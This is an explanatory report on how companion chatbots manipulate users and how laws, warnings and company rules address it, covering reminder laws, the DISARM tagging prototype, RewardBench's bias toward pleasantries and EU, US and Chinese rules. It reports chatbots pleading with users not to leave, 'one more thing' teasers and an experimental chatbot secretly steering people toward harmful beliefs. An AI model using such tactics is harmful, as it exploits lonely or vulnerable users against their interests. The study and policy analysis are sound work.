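UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by two public health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human will do little for people who knew that when they chose it. They also think that reminders could deepen the distress of someone who is already isolated. For example, a widow who has just told her companion chatbot about her day may already know it isn't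 human, and a pop-up saying so may only remind her that she has nobody else to tell.

Reminders that a chatbot is artificial might even increase the risk that users disclose private information. According to WUWM (2026), the two researchers argue that people may confide more when reminded of this, although what they type lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. This fits the evidence that some people tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person.

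Neither side has tested its case in these articles. MSUToday (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. The closest thing to a test is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, in which labelling a reply as an AI's lowered people's trust in it but not its influence on their judgement. The experiment used one label on one reply, so it can't show what repeated reminders would do.

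Other experiments show that knowing they are talking to an AI doesn't stop people from responding to it socially. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew this and still grew sadder about parting from the AI. But because all of them knew, the trial can't show whether a reminder every ten minutes would have made them less sad.

There are good reasons to doubt that reminding users they are talking to an AI would weaken the effect. Someone who feels guilty about leaving may have no false belief for the reminder to correct. The standard reminder also omits that the company profits if users stay, which they may not know. A notice such as "This app earns more when you chat for longer" would at least be relevant to deciding whether to leave.

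Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite research in which people stopped noticing computer security warnings that they saw often. They also cite experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. Such disclosure can backfire, because people may give biased advice too much weight or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. For example, a patient who learns that her doctor earns a fee for a treatment might accept the treatment to avoid seeming to accuse him of greed.

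The timing that some laws prescribe is another problem. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. In the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a reminder on that schedule would rarely if ever have reached anyone. It would affect almost only people who use a chatbot for hours at a time. They may need help most, but they are also the least likely to be surprised that their companion is software.

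### Flagging manipulation as it happens

A warning could instead identify the manipulative tactic in a particular reply. Smith and colleagues built a prototype called DISARM, described in an October 2026 paper. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice tells the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under any suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and explains how the tactic works and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows how many replies so far have used such tactics.

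To test the prototype, the researchers recruited 488 American adults interested in getting advice from an AI. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and then chose a topic from those they were least sure about. They exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that was secretly set up to move them towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards risky investments. All participants used the same chatbot, but only 238, chosen at random, saw the warnings.

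Participants who saw the warnings moved an average of 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not, a reduction of 78% (Cohen's *d* = 0.5). They also rated the chatbot's intentions much lower (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and were less inclined to follow its advice, though that difference was smaller.

The researchers classified the 1,927 messages that participants in the warned group sent. Fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. About 40% showed no resistance, and 28% argued with the content, for example by asking for sources. Participants whose messages more often showed no resistance also moved further towards the harmful belief. But participants chose how to respond, so people who were hard to persuade may have argued more.

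This is a large effect for a warning, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for general reminders. However, the researchers tested the tags only on a manipulative chatbot, and a notice that a chatbot "could be manipulative" might make people equally resistant to good advice from an honest one. They also didn't compare the full interface with a one-line warning, which might have worked nearly as well. Some participants may have guessed the study's purpose from the tags and kept their second rating close to their first. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether people would still read the tags after a month.

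The greatest obstacle to using DISARM is that its tags came from the chatbot itself. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Commercial chatbots won't disclose their tactics this way, so a version that worked with them would have to recognise the tactics from the text.

Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulative replies and gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model given the same task agreed with them barely more than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. If trained researchers often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, a warning system built on such judgements would miss many manipulative replies and flag many others that are not.

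### Tests and company rules

Tests can also catch a behaviour before a company releases a model, but some existing tests reward social cues. Chat makes up a quarter of the total score in RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models. Cheng and colleagues found that the "correct" answers in the chat section sounded more human than the rejected ones. In one case, the answer marked correct begins "Sure, I can help with that!" and the rejected one answers the question directly. Their less human-like model did worse on this section and better on the others, including reasoning and safety. A developer who selects models by such a test will therefore favour pleasantries without intending to.

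The difficulty of labelling replies also limits general tests for manipulation. Narrower tests are easier to judge. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells, the two judges agreed almost perfectly, and any company or regulator could repeat that audit cheaply after every update. Such a test would show clearly whether a chatbot engages in one harmful behaviour, though it would not detect flattery or fishing for personal details.

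Companies have also published rules for their own models. In October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec gained a section on users' ties to the real world, which says the assistant should support people's other relationships and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may give emotional support but should help the person find other sources of support, and should not foster engagement or reliance that the person would not endorse on reflection. A chatbot that pleaded with a user to stay because it needed them would breach both documents.

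Evidence that models follow these rules comes mainly from the companies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of its difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the version released that August. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the test, decided what counted as a good answer and used software to score the responses. Judging by the 50% score, a leading company's main product was failing half of these difficult conversations two months earlier.

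A published rule lets people hold a company to its word, but it doesn't bind anyone else. The five companion apps that used manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit came from other companies, which have more to gain from users' attachment. The sixth app used no such farewells, which shows that a companion app can operate without them.

### What the laws require

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills across the United States in 2026, 16 of which became law. California and New York had acted earlier, and the European Union and China have broader rules.

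The EU's AI Act covers both companion apps and general-purpose assistants. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour harmfully by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

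Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers must give this information by the first interaction, but the Act does not require them to repeat it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition could include general-purpose assistants, where most social use of AI takes place. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three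 hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more use or giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

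New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. They must also refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A companion without memory could therefore fall outside the law even if it pleaded with users.

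China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with emotional influence far more directly than the American laws do. It covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, and prohibited them from manipulating users' emotions to induce unreasonable decisions or making dependence a design goal. It required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required emotional companions to provide an easy way to exit, and to stop promptly and without obstruction when a user asked to leave. The draft indicates what the regulator wanted, but companies must follow the final rules, whose wording may differ.

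### One message under these laws

Suppose an adult tells a companion app she is going to bed, and it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you." She knows it is an AI but stays a few more minutes.

| Law | Does it reach the message? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not, unless significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No, if she knows it is an AI |
| California SB 243 | No |
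| New York companion law | No |
| China's rules, as drafted in December 2025 | Yes |

In New York, the app could legally send the message seconds after notifying her that it isn't human. In California, it wouldn't have to give her the notice, because she already knows that. If she were fifteen and the operator knew it, the app would have to suggest a break every three hours, but it could still send messages pleading with her to stay whenever she tried to take one.

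Article 5 is the hardest to apply. The message is a fair example of a manipulative technique, since it makes her stay after she had decided to go. But losing a few minutes of sleep is not significant harm. The case would be stronger against an app that did this every night to a user who was losing sleep, failing at work and withdrawing from her friends. A regulator would still have to show that the pleas caused the harm, which none of the studies of heavy users has established.

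The second ban in Article 5 might help if the user were a child or had a disability. Loneliness is not on its list, although a lawyer could try to argue that severe isolation is a "social situation". The company could also say that none of its staff wrote the line. That defence looks weak, because the European Commission accepts in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it.

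The Chinese draft would cover the message most easily because it regulates what a service does when a user tries to leave. An official would need to show only that the user asked to go and the service tried to keep her, without proving harm or defining manipulation. Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, took the same approach for minors. As drafted, it would require operators to prevent chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a young user wants to end a conversation.

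Rules like these are easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation, for the same reason that a test of farewells is easier to score, but they are also easier to evade. The teaser about "one more thing", which kept De Freitas and colleagues' participants longest, involves no distress and hardly looks like an obstacle. A company that replaced every needy plea with a teaser would comply with the Washington bill as drafted and probably keep its users longer.

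Authorities have also used older laws against companion apps. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million for breaking privacy law, including through inadequate age checks. That September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, among them Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companions and make money from engagement. Families have also sued. Smith and colleagues cite a January 2026 Reuters report that Google and an AI company had settled a Florida mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. A settlement can change how a company behaves, but it doesn't produce a court ruling on whether a chatbot may ask a user not to leave.
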